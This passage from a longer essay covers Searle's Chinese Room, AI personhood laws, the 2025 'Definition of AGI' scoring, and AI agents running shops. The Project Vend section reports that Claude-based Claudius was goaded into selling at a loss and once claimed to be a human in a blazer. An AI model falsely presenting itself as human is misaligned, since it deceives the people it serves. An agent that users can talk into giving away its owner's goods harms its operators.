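Riker's argument also needs the premise that a program cannot by itself produce a mind. John Searle had tried to establish this in 1980, in the paper that gave "strong AI" its philosophical meaning.

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and can tell the characters apart only by shape. The people outside call the batches a script (background knowledge about, say, restaurants), a story and some questions. The rules tell him which shapes to hand back in response to which others, and the people outside call these responses "answers". Eventually the rules and his skill at following them improve so much that his answers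 are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English. An outsider would find both sets of answers equally good, but Searle understands words like "hamburger" in the English stories and still doesn't know what any of the Chinese characters mean.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning in three steps:

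1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system running it thereby understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

In 1984 Searle gave a more general version of his argument. Programs are purely formal, which means they operate on symbols by their shape (syntax). Minds have contents, so their states mean something (semantics). Syntax is not enough for semantics, so running a program is not enough for having a mind. The Chinese room is meant to support the premise that syntax is not enough for semantics, and most of the dispute is about whether it does.

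### Three replies and Searle's answers

The systems reply is that the man is only one component, like a computer's processor, and that the whole system of man, rule book and notes understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and follow them in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand a word of Chinese. Searle adds that if input, output and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too, since at some level of description it also processes information.

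In his memorizing answer, Searle assumes that nothing inside a man could understand Chinese unless the man did. Jack Copeland doubts this, because parts of a person's brain solve the equations needed to catch a ball even when the person can't. David Cole develops the point by imagining that someone asks the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The answers won't describe Searle and will express memories and opinions that aren't his, so if the program creates any understanding, it belongs to a second mind that Searle is merely running. Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that such a disembodied understanding could exist without affecting the consciousness of the people carrying out the program. Cole's reply doesn't show that there is a second mind, but it shows that Searle's ignorance of Chinese is poor evidence against one.

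According to the robot reply, a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is, but one with cameras and arms might learn the word as people do, by seeing, making and eating hamburgers. Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot. The camera's signals reach him as more symbols, and the symbols he hands out move the robot's arms, but he knows neither fact and understands no more than before. He also points out that anyone who makes this reply gives up part of strong AI by admitting that symbol manipulation alone isn't enough. Jerry Fodor accepted that point but thought the rest of Searle's answer proved too little. If meaning depends on the right kind of causal connection between a symbol and the world, Searle may have shown only that a man passing symbols by hand is the wrong kind.

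In the brain-simulator reply, a program copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle replaces the nerves with water pipes and has the man open and close valves according to the rules. Neither the man nor the plumbing understands Chinese, he argues, so the program has copied the pattern of the firings without the brain's power to cause understanding. Searle can't rely here on what he would notice from inside, so he has to appeal to the intuition that plumbing doesn't think. Zenon Pylyshyn challenged Searle by imagining that surgeons replace your brain cells one at a time with chips that do the same job. You would keep talking exactly as before, but if Searle is right, you would at some stage stop meaning anything by it, and it is hard to say when.

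### Where the dispute stands

Searle and most of his critics still disagreed when he died in 2025. The main change is that the program he imagined now more or less exists. In 2001 Robert Damper could still dismiss the argument because a program able to pass for a Chinese speaker was science fiction. In 2025 researchers at the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a language model. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular character, the judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time.

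Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* contends that language models fatally undermine Searle's argument. These models differ from the programs Searle had in mind, whose programmers wrote the scripts by hand. Training gives a model internal states that relate to one another somewhat as the things they represent do. On some theories, meaning consists of such relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a state that represents kiwis because of its links to the states for "bird" and "flightless". Other theories require a causal link to actual kiwis, which a model has only indirectly, through people who wrote about them or photographed them.

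Searle would not have to accept either theory. A language model's work is arithmetic, so the man in the room could do it with a pencil. A model with 100 billion adjustable values needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce each fragment of a word. At one per second, he would need more than 6,000 years per fragment. Dennett thought this slowness mattered, because a system that can't keep up with its surroundings isn't intelligent. Tim Maudlin disagreed. Even if speed doesn't matter, intuitions about understanding are unreliable in a case so far from anyone's experience. Language models have made Searle's example much less fanciful, but they have not settled whether syntax can be enough for semantics.

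Asking the model whether it understands language doesn't settle the question. The encyclopedia reports that in 2024 ChatGPT claimed to understand English words and then, when asked about Searle, agreed that it lacked genuine comprehension. Its training data contains both opinions, and its developers can influence which one it expresses.

If the argument is sound, it limits what a program can understand but not what it can do. Searle assumes that the man's answers are as good as a native speaker's. A computer could therefore diagnose diseases, write laws and run a starship without refuting him, and any job could be automated even if he is right. Searle also thought that machines can think. He wrote of human beings that "we are precisely such machines", and he allowed that an artifact might have a mind if its hardware had the same causal powers as a brain. Data has a fictional "positronic"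 brain, so Searle could have let him go free, provided that something other than the program was responsible for Data's understanding.

### Why most definitions of AGI leave consciousness out

This gap between doing and understanding is a major reason AGI researchers define their goal by performance. In Searle's example, two speakers give equally good answers but only one understands, so no test of their answers can distinguish them. If a definition required this kind of understanding, Louvois's problem would arise every time a company released a model. Such a definition would also be wrong for many purposes. Gubrud could assess a military threat without establishing whether a machine was conscious, and an employer can do the same when judging whether a machine can do an accountant's job.

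Some philosophers think this leaves out something essential. Searle came to hold that real understanding must at least potentially be conscious, and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad has argued that even a robot with working senses would lack the feeling of understanding. On these views, a system without experience is at best a very good imitation of general intelligence. Anyone who defines AGI by performance can accept this, because an imitation that performs well enough still meets their definition.

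Penrose's objection is different because it concerns what computers can do. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system able to do ordinary arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. Penrose argues from this that no computation can reproduce conscious mathematical insight, but David Chalmers and others have disputed the argument. If Penrose is right, unconscious programs will fall short of people at some task, and a broad enough test of performance should reveal it, so the definition of strong AI still wouldn't have to mention consciousness.

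Consciousness matters much more for deciding how people should treat a machine. Maddox could have used a definition based on performance to work out how useful a thousand Datas would be, which he already knew, but not whether it was wrong to make them.

### Assessments of today's models

Since nobody can measure consciousness directly, researchers look for indirect evidence. In 2023 a group led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long listed 14 properties that a conscious system should have according to at least one of the main scientific theories of consciousness, then checked existing AI systems for them. They found no strong candidate for consciousness, but no obvious technical barrier to building one.

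In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) also reason from how the systems work rather than from their output. They do not rule out artificial consciousness, but they argue that the architecture of current neural networks makes it unlikely. They also argue that even a conscious model would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, a problem that grows as developers run models in swarms. If 1,000 copies of a model work together for an hour and then stop, it is unclear whether a right would belong to the model, to each copy or to the group. This problem would remain even if the argument from architecture failed. That argument is less secure, because theories disagree about which architectures can support consciousness. Aguirre also works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

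In research published in April 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team looked inside a model instead. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), an opinion piece by Tony Rost in The Regulatory Review, describes the work. The team found internal states that resemble emotions and reported that these states causally affect the model's behavior. In the terms used for Data, this is evidence about access. The researchers cautioned that it does not show whether the model feels anything, which is the question of experience.

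Rost also cites a survey of 582 AI researchers. Their median estimate of the probability that AI will have inner experiences of some kind in the next ten years was between 25 and 30 percent. These estimates are expert opinion rather than measurement, but they show that many people in the field do not consider the idea absurd.

### American laws that deny AI personhood

At least four American states already have laws in force that exclude AI from legal personhood, though the laws work in different ways.

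Idaho was first to deny AI legal personhood, in 2022. Under its statute, AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" "shall not be granted personhood" (quoted in Liebman, 2026, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*). The bill's sponsor had warned of orangutans with legal rights, a tree that owned itself and a brothel staffed by robots. Utah's law, *Legal personhood restricted* (Utah Legislature, 2024), took effect in May 2024. It bars courts, legislators and other public bodies from giving AI legal personhood or recognizing that it has any. The ban also covers bodies of water and atmospheric gases.

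North Dakota's 2023 law is narrower than some lists of these laws suggest. The original bill would have denied personhood even to corporations, but Liebman explains that legislators removed the prohibition and passed a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's code. Tennessee similarly narrowed a bill in April 2026. The original defined "life" biologically and limited "natural person" to living members of *Homo sapiens*, but the Senate replaced both provisions with a single clarification, according to LegiList's *SB 837*. Under the enacted version, summarized in FastDemocracy's *HB 849*, "person" does not include AI, "a computer algorithm, a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine".

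Other proposals go further by making claims about minds. Ohio's House Bill 469 would establish that no AI system possesses "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI to include software that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions", so Ohio would be answering Searle's question by law. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that the state's legislators were unlikely to pass any AI rules before their December deadline. A Missouri bill would declare AI systems "non-sentient entities" and prevent anyone from marrying one, according to the summary in the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769*. Oklahoma's House passed a personhood bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but LegiList's *HB 3546* shows no action after April 21.

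Supporters mostly worry that a company whose software injures someone might blame the AI. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Kentucky legislator announced a bill in September 2026 that would stop people from using AI as a shield from criminal liability. In 2017, the European Parliament had suggested the opposite approach, a possible status of "electronic person" for some robots.

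Legislators can do all this without defining intelligence or consciousness because legal personhood has never depended on either. Under the dominant theory that Liebman describes, a legal person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties. Corporations, cities and ships already qualify, even though a ship has no feelings. Legislators who withhold the status from AI are likewise deciding who can own property, sue and be sued, without making a finding about what goes on inside a machine. Utah defines "legal personhood" as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or of another kind of person, and a state court there could not recognize Data as a person even if he met all three of Maddox's criteria.

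Rost objects that such laws close the question for good, since none of them expires or requires a scientific review. He proposes a clause that would force legislators to vote again after ten years, or a review that begins if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. This is a strong objection to the Ohio and Missouri bills, which would write a disputed factual claim into law. It has less force against the Idaho and Utah laws, because their bans do not mention consciousness and a later legislature could repeal them. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, argues in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that Utah's law is vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026.

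These laws leave much of the liability problem unsolved. They prevent an AI from being the defendant, but an injured person may still have to work out whether to sue the developer, the company that used the model or the employee who gave it instructions. The laws also don't cover corporations. Although an AI in Idaho cannot own a bank account, the ban does not stop a company's owners from letting an AI manage the money in the company's account.

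## A test of near-human intelligence: the 2025 "Definition of AGI"

Maddox took Data's ability to learn as a sign of intelligence, but nobody at the hearing asked how much learning was enough. In October 2025, 33 researchers and executives tried to answer that kind of question with numbers in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025). They define AGI as an AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", meaning the breadth and level of such an adult's abilities. They list those abilities, assign tests and points to each, and add up the points. A score of 100 percent means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57 percent.

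The group includes people who disagree about many other things. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. His co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; Gary Marcus, who quickly rejected the claim that AGI arrived in 2023; and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human intelligence behind the list.

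### Where the ten abilities come from

Psychologists call it the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It rests on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, someone who does well on one vocabulary test will probably do well on another, which suggests that both draw on the same ability. Based on a century of such studies, CHC theory arranges abilities in three layers. The bottom layer has dozens of narrow abilities, such as tracing a path through a maze. These belong to broad abilities in the middle layer, such as visual processing. The top layer is general intelligence, or *g*, which reflects the tendency of people who are good at one broad ability to be good at the others. Nearly all the major IQ tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this scheme, at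 least implicitly.

One version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and bodily movement, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues leave those three out because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors or muscles. They adapt the rest into ten abilities worth 10 points each, though they accept that other weights could be reasonable. They give reasoning no extra weight because they doubt that reasoning puzzles predict AI's performance on many other tests the way they predict people's performance.

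It helps that the definition's list of abilities predates the dispute over AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates the definition highly because a developer can't pass by excelling at a favorable subset of abilities, or quietly narrow the list after seeing the results. However, the weights and the adaptation to machines are newer choices, and they affect the score.

### How the points add up

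| Ability (10 points each) | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, essays, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Logic, finding rules, planning, working out what others know | 0 | 7 |
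| Working memory | Holding and changing words, sounds and images; following a long film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering people, stories and instructions days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly; not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognizing, generating and reasoning about images; searching a scene | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, speaking naturally, judging rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
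| Speed | Reading, writing, calculating, reacting, using a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability is split into narrower ones with their own points, and many of the pass marks come from exams for people. A model earns both points for science if it gets the top grade in two of three subjects (physics, chemistry and biology) on Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. One reasoning test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker works out which shape completes a pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues use two unpublished sets, each in pictures and in words. In each format, a model gets one point if it beats at least half of people and two if it beats at least 90 percent.

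GPT-5 earned two of these four points. Adam Khoja, one of the co-authors, explains why in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), written with Laura Hiscott. The article reports that leading models did worse than most people when shown the puzzles as pictures but better than most when given written descriptions. This suggests that the models could find the rule but had trouble seeing the shapes. An engineer had found something similar with another set of puzzles, where enlarging the grid made models much worse at solving them.

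Some tests are all or nothing. To earn the four points for not inventing facts, a model must give false answers to fewer than 5 percent of a set of obscure questions, without searching the internet. GPT-5 got more than 30 percent wrong and earned nothing, as would a model with a 6 percent error rate. The speed tests count the time a model spends "thinking", and GPT-5 was slow with images, sound and a mouse, so it scored no higher than GPT-4 on speed, even though both read and write faster than any human.

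Full marks are harder to get than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. The matrices are designed so that most people would lose points. The mathematics section includes competition problems and multivariable calculus, which many lawyers and doctors could not do. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100 percent describes someone "highly proficient" who has mastered every area, not a typical college graduate. They scored two models but no people, so it isn't clear what total an ordinary educated adult would get. A model that scored 85 percent might be well short of AGI by this definition and still outscore most of its users.

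The definition also lets anyone grade a model with the best tests available instead of a fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for a company to train its model on the answers, but two careful graders might reach somewhat different totals, so a difference of one or two points is weak evidence of a difference in ability.

### Why GPT-5 scored zero for memory

To test long-term memory storage, a tester tells the model something, gives it 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences, and then asks about the original information in a new session with external tools switched off. The tester might introduce several fictional people and later ask which one is the botanist. Other tests use the plot of a short story, a phone number, or a procedure for cleaning up a certain kind of data.

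GPT-5 fails because its adjustable values stay fixed after training. It can use whatever is in the current conversation, but the conversation does not change the model. Khoja and Hiscott call this "amnesia". Suppose an accountant spends Monday teaching a model her firm's new balance sheet format. By the end of the day it may follow the format perfectly, but on Tuesday she has to explain everything again. A new employee with the same problem would probably soon lose his job, even if he were very good at calculus.

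The usual remedy is a long context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. The accountant can save Monday's conversation and paste it in on Tuesday, so that the model reads about Monday instead of remembering it. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as working memory, and they call its use here a "capability contortion", a strength that covers for a weakness. Rereading the whole record for each task takes a lot of computation, and a very long record can overload the model's ability to pick out what matters. They conclude that the method fails for work that depends on days or weeks of accumulated experience. They also don't count a search through stored documents, which retrieves facts but doesn't build up experience. They have in mind something more like a small added module whose values keep changing as the model works.

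Someone who defines AGI by what a system can do might object that if the accountant's software reloads the right notes by itself every morning and the balance sheets come out correctly, it seems odd to deny the system credit because of where it keeps the information. People use notebooks too. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind prefer to test the whole system, including its tools, and under that approach good notes could presumably earn some of these points. But the objection holds only if the notes retain what the system needs. A person who has done a job for a year has learned thousands of things that nobody wrote down, and a system that relies on notes may never recover them. Running the 48-hour tests with the notes switched on as well as off would be a good way to find out.

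### Models since GPT-5

Nobody seems to have published a total for a newer model. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, relied on the 2025 scores. The 57 percent figure is therefore for a model that is well over a year old, and it does not show how far current models are from AGI.

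On other tests, AI has improved enormously at mathematics, but GPT-5 already had full marks for it here. A model that could help prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis would get the same 10 points as one that can do undergraduate calculus. Because the test aims to measure human-level ability, the score can stay the same while AI makes some of its most impressive advances.

Vision is still a weakness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper published in late November, tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right on repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question. Across all the models,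 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

The evidence on memory is indirect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's score in a set of unfamiliar games rose from 62.7 percent to over 98 percent when software preserved its reasoning between requests. Better record-keeping can evidently help a lot within a task, but the model is still rereading its earlier reasoning, and the games don't test what a model remembers a week later.

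Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps, but thought memory storage would need a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja gave a 50 percent chance that a publicly released model would score at least 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. He later added a note to their article saying that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

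### When an average hides a missing ability

A system that scores 90 percent on nine abilities and zero on memory storage may be unable to hold down a job, even though its average of 81 percent sounds close to human level. Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar warning about their own total and recommend always reporting the ten separate scores.

Fares Fourati, a researcher at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, wanted a single number without this flaw. One candidate is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. The imaginary system's geometric mean is zero because one of its scores is zero. That may be too harsh a penalty for one missing ability, and the measure is certainly unstable. If the missing ability improves from zero to 10 percent, the average rises only from 81 to 82 percent, but the geometric mean jumps from zero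 to 72 percent.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing between these two by using a family of averages that contains both. Write the ten scores as fractions, s₁ to s₁₀. For any number p other than zero, the generalized mean is

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, in which a strength fully makes up for a weakness. As p approaches zero it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. As p falls toward minus infinity, only the worst score matters. Fourati's measure is the average value of M(p) as p runs from −1 to 1:

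Coherence score = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

GPT-5 scores 58 percent at p = 1, 50 percent at p = ½, 16 percent at p = 0, and almost nothing at p = −½ and p = −1. Fourati's figure of 58 percent is one point higher than the total now published. Over the whole range, GPT-5 averages 24 percent and GPT-4 averages 7 percent.

GPT-5's score for memory storage is zero, so its geometric mean should be zero too. It is 16 in that list because Fourati replaces every zero with one in a million. With the published scores, using one in a thousand instead raises GPT-5's geometric mean from about 15 percent to about 31 and adds about five points to its coherence score, even though nobody can measure memory precisely enough to tell the two values apart.

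Fourati argues that 24 percent is realistic because it is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which versions of the model scored roughly 10 and 18 percent. But two models and a few similar percentages are weak support for a formula. A better argument is that human abilities depend on one another, so a severe deficit in one usually affects others. People with poor working memory, for instance, reason less well.

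Some deficits don't undermine general intelligence. A deaf person who scored zero for auditory processing and full marks for everything else would have an ordinary average of 90 percent but only about 38 on Fourati's measure, and nobody would conclude that this person lacked general intelligence. Profound amnesia is far more disabling, but the formula treats the two alike because it depends only on the size of a gap, not on which ability is missing. The ten separate scores show which ability is missing, so someone who knows the job can judge which gaps matter.

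### Three other definitions

The oldest of the main alternatives doesn't refer to people at all. In 2007 Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", as Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, quotes them. They called the formal version universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over all environments μ

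Here π is the agent, the system whose intelligence is being measured. An environment μ is anything a computer could simulate that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze, a game of chess or a stock market. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, on a scale from zero to one. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. One that takes 10 bits to specify has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits about one in a million.

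The formula combines breadth and level in one number, and it would apply to a person, a crow or an alien. It sets no threshold for AGI because it doesn't include human performance. No program can calculate K for every environment, and the result depends on the programming language used to measure the lengths. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes one test based on a similar idea, built by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, which places agents in automatically generated environments and measures how well they adapt. The ten abilities in the 2025 definition are much easier to test, but they reflect what humans happen to be good at.

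In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, a software engineer then at Google, argued against measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can achieve almost any level of skill at a given task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A chess program that has played 40 million games may beat someone who has played 40, but the person has learned more from each game. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In outline, his formula takes how far a system had to go beyond what it already knew, divides this by the prior knowledge and experience it needed, and averages the result over a range of tasks. By this standard, Bach's complaint that language models have to read the whole internet is a criticism of their intelligence as well as their cost.

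Chollet turned the idea into puzzles called ARC, in which the solver sees a few colored grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 are later versions. Hendrycks and colleagues test this kind of ability with matrices and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning, which together are worth 5 of the 100 points. A system could get full marks on both and still fall far short of their definition, while a very efficient learner that had not yet been taught history or calculus would score badly on their test but well on Chollet's. Their test is plausibly useful to an employer, who wants to know what a system can do now, and Chollet's to someone forecasting the next ten years, who may care more about how quickly it learns.

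DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, the grid of breadth and level described earlier, also compares machines with people but uses different tasks. Morris and colleagues want tests that resemble things people value in real life, even if those are harder to automate or score. Repeating a list of nonsense words, an ordinary item in the 2025 definition, would be a poor test by that standard. Their levels depend on a system's minimum performance across most tasks, so excellence at mathematics can't make up for a poor score elsewhere, as it can when scores are simply added. But the minimum doesn't have to hold for every task. If memory storage accounted for only a tenth of the tasks, a system without any could still count as competent, though the 2025 definition would never give it 100 percent.

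DeepMind has since moved closer to the psychological approach. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg and Meredith Ringel Morris, divide intelligence into ten faculties of their own and propose plotting a "cognitive profile" of each system from its performance on tasks it has not seen. Many of those tasks did not exist when the framework came out in March 2026, so DeepMind announced a public contest to create them.

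### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

Repeating a list of digits is a useful memory test for people because most can manage only about seven. A longer span indicates that someone can hold more in mind, and it also predicts how well they reason. A language model can copy the digits from its input, so the same test seems to reveal much less about it. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text but zero out of ten for reasoning, a combination that would be very strange in a person.

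*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes between using a test score to describe how a model did on the questions, to measure an underlying ability, and to predict what the model will do elsewhere. Evidence for one use doesn't automatically support another, and comparing different families of models requires evidence that the questions mean the same thing for each. In one case the paper cites, rankings of models by human psychological questionnaires did not match how the models behaved on related tasks, and for sexism and racism the rankings ran in opposite directions. Those questionnaires concern attitudes, where a model can easily say one thing and do another, so the result is only a reason for caution about tests of ability. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) raises a more basic question, whether applying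 CHC theory to language models is a category error.

Some evidence supports the other side. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac examined 591 language models on 12 tests and found that models good at one test tended to be good at the others, the pattern that led psychologists to propose *g*. However, the computing power used in training could explain much of this. Larger models are better at nearly everything, just as richer schools may get better results in every subject, and that alone would not show that the models have underlying human-like abilities. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that psychology already had a definition of general intelligence when the dispute about AI began, and that responses to early claims about GPT-4 divided along much the same lines as the old argument over *g*.

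Defenders of the 2025 definition don't need to win that argument, because they can treat each test as a task that educated adults can do and that a model either can or can't. A model that forgets the accountant's instructions overnight has a real limitation whether or not "long-term memory storage" refers to anything inside it. But the total then becomes a count of tasks passed, and it is no longer clear that it measures intelligence or that a model with a higher total will do better at something outside the tests.

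### Whether to keep AGI as a goal

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the field should stop aiming at AGI. In *Stop treating "AGI" as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), they argue that the word creates an illusion of consensus, since people who mean different things by it appear to share a goal. A vague goal is also hard to test, which makes it easy to claim progress toward it. And deciding what counts as general involves values as well as science. For example, the 2025 definition gives one point each to planning and keeping a musical beat. That weighting may be right, but no experiment could establish it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would prefer many specific goals, with more people involved in choosing them.

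Others doubt that generality is a coherent target. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has long said that human intelligence is itself specialized, so "human-level" and "general" differ. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, said in ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that the G in AGI "probably means there will never be a single test". In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton make the more practical objection that no particular level of ability will bring sudden economic effects, because businesses take years to adopt a technology and reorganize around it.

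Khoja and Hiscott answer that people will keep making forecasts about AGI, and that a precise definition lets others compare them. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that AGI was about a decade away, while leaders of Anthropic expected AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in many fields by 2026 or 2027. Both predictions could come true if Karpathy's AGI has to learn on the job and the AI that Anthropic's leaders expect does not. A definition with ten separate scores would at least show where the two sides disagree. LeCun's point is also less damaging to a definition that openly takes an educated human as its standard and does not claim to measure unlimited generality.

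Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is harder to answer, but the 2025 definition is mostly consistent with it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation, and they use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They also distinguish AGI from AI that can carry out an entire AI research program, engineer a pandemic virus or run sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids. Any of these could come before or after AGI. Governments that waited for a score of 100 percent before preparing for such systems could act far too late, since an AI that forgets every conversation from the day before might still be able to design a dangerous virus.

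## An AI that runs a shop: what autonomy requires

The 2025 definition tests one ability at a time, but a shopkeeper has to use many of them together for months, mostly without being told what to do next. In the spring of 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents, signed a three-year lease on a shop on Union Street and put an AI agent called Luna, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, in charge. Luna got a budget of $100,000, a company payment card and a connection to the internet, and its instructions were to set up a shop and run it profitably (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

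### From a vending machine to a shop

Luna had a forerunner in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop for about a month in 2025, consisting of a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which were to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. Under those instructions, it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service.

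When Anthropic's Claude ran a store under the name Claudius, it sold goods below cost, gave discounts and lost money (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*). Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend* (December 2025), reports that employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Wall Street Journal reporters later talked a similar machine into giving away its entire stock. According to Fortune (2026), Andon Labs nevertheless soon found a vending machine too small a test and moved on to whole shops and cafés.

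Running a shop is a much bigger job. Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff. It watches the premises through security cameras and deals with suppliers by email and phone. Fortune reports that Andon Labs' businesses have a lead agent, which acts as chief executive, and sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) says the human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves. They don't always take payments. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who had to order a soda from Luna by telephone while a clerk stood at the counter. Luna apparently misheard the brand name, Olipop, and replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops.

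Luna is less independent than Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, suggests when he says that these businesses have no human "decision-makers". The first worker it dismissed had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier, and had issued warnings and arranged extra training, but then it lost track of the policy. Andon Labs eventually asked it to search its memory for its own rules and to consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

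The shop has lost a lot of money, though reports differ on how much. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports a loss of $62,000 in the first four months. When the SFGate reporter visited in September, monitors in the shop showed that $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left, which implies a loss of about $40,000. Huxiu also reports that Luna fell behind on the rent, which may explain part of the difference, because unpaid rent adds to a loss without reducing cash.

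Either figure is a poor result for an agent whose one instruction was to make a profit. But it is weak evidence of how Luna compares with a human manager, because no person ran a second shop with the same lease, budget and location. New boutiques often lose money, and the founders told reporters before the opening that they didn't expect a lucrative business, as SFist (2026) notes. But soon after the opening, Luna forecast a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

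Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has similar problems with a different model. Its manager, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and started with $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that within about a month Mona had spent more than $16,000 and the café had taken in $5,700. Mona had arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened wholesale accounts and secured permits for outdoor seating, but it had also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves. The café was still losing money in November.

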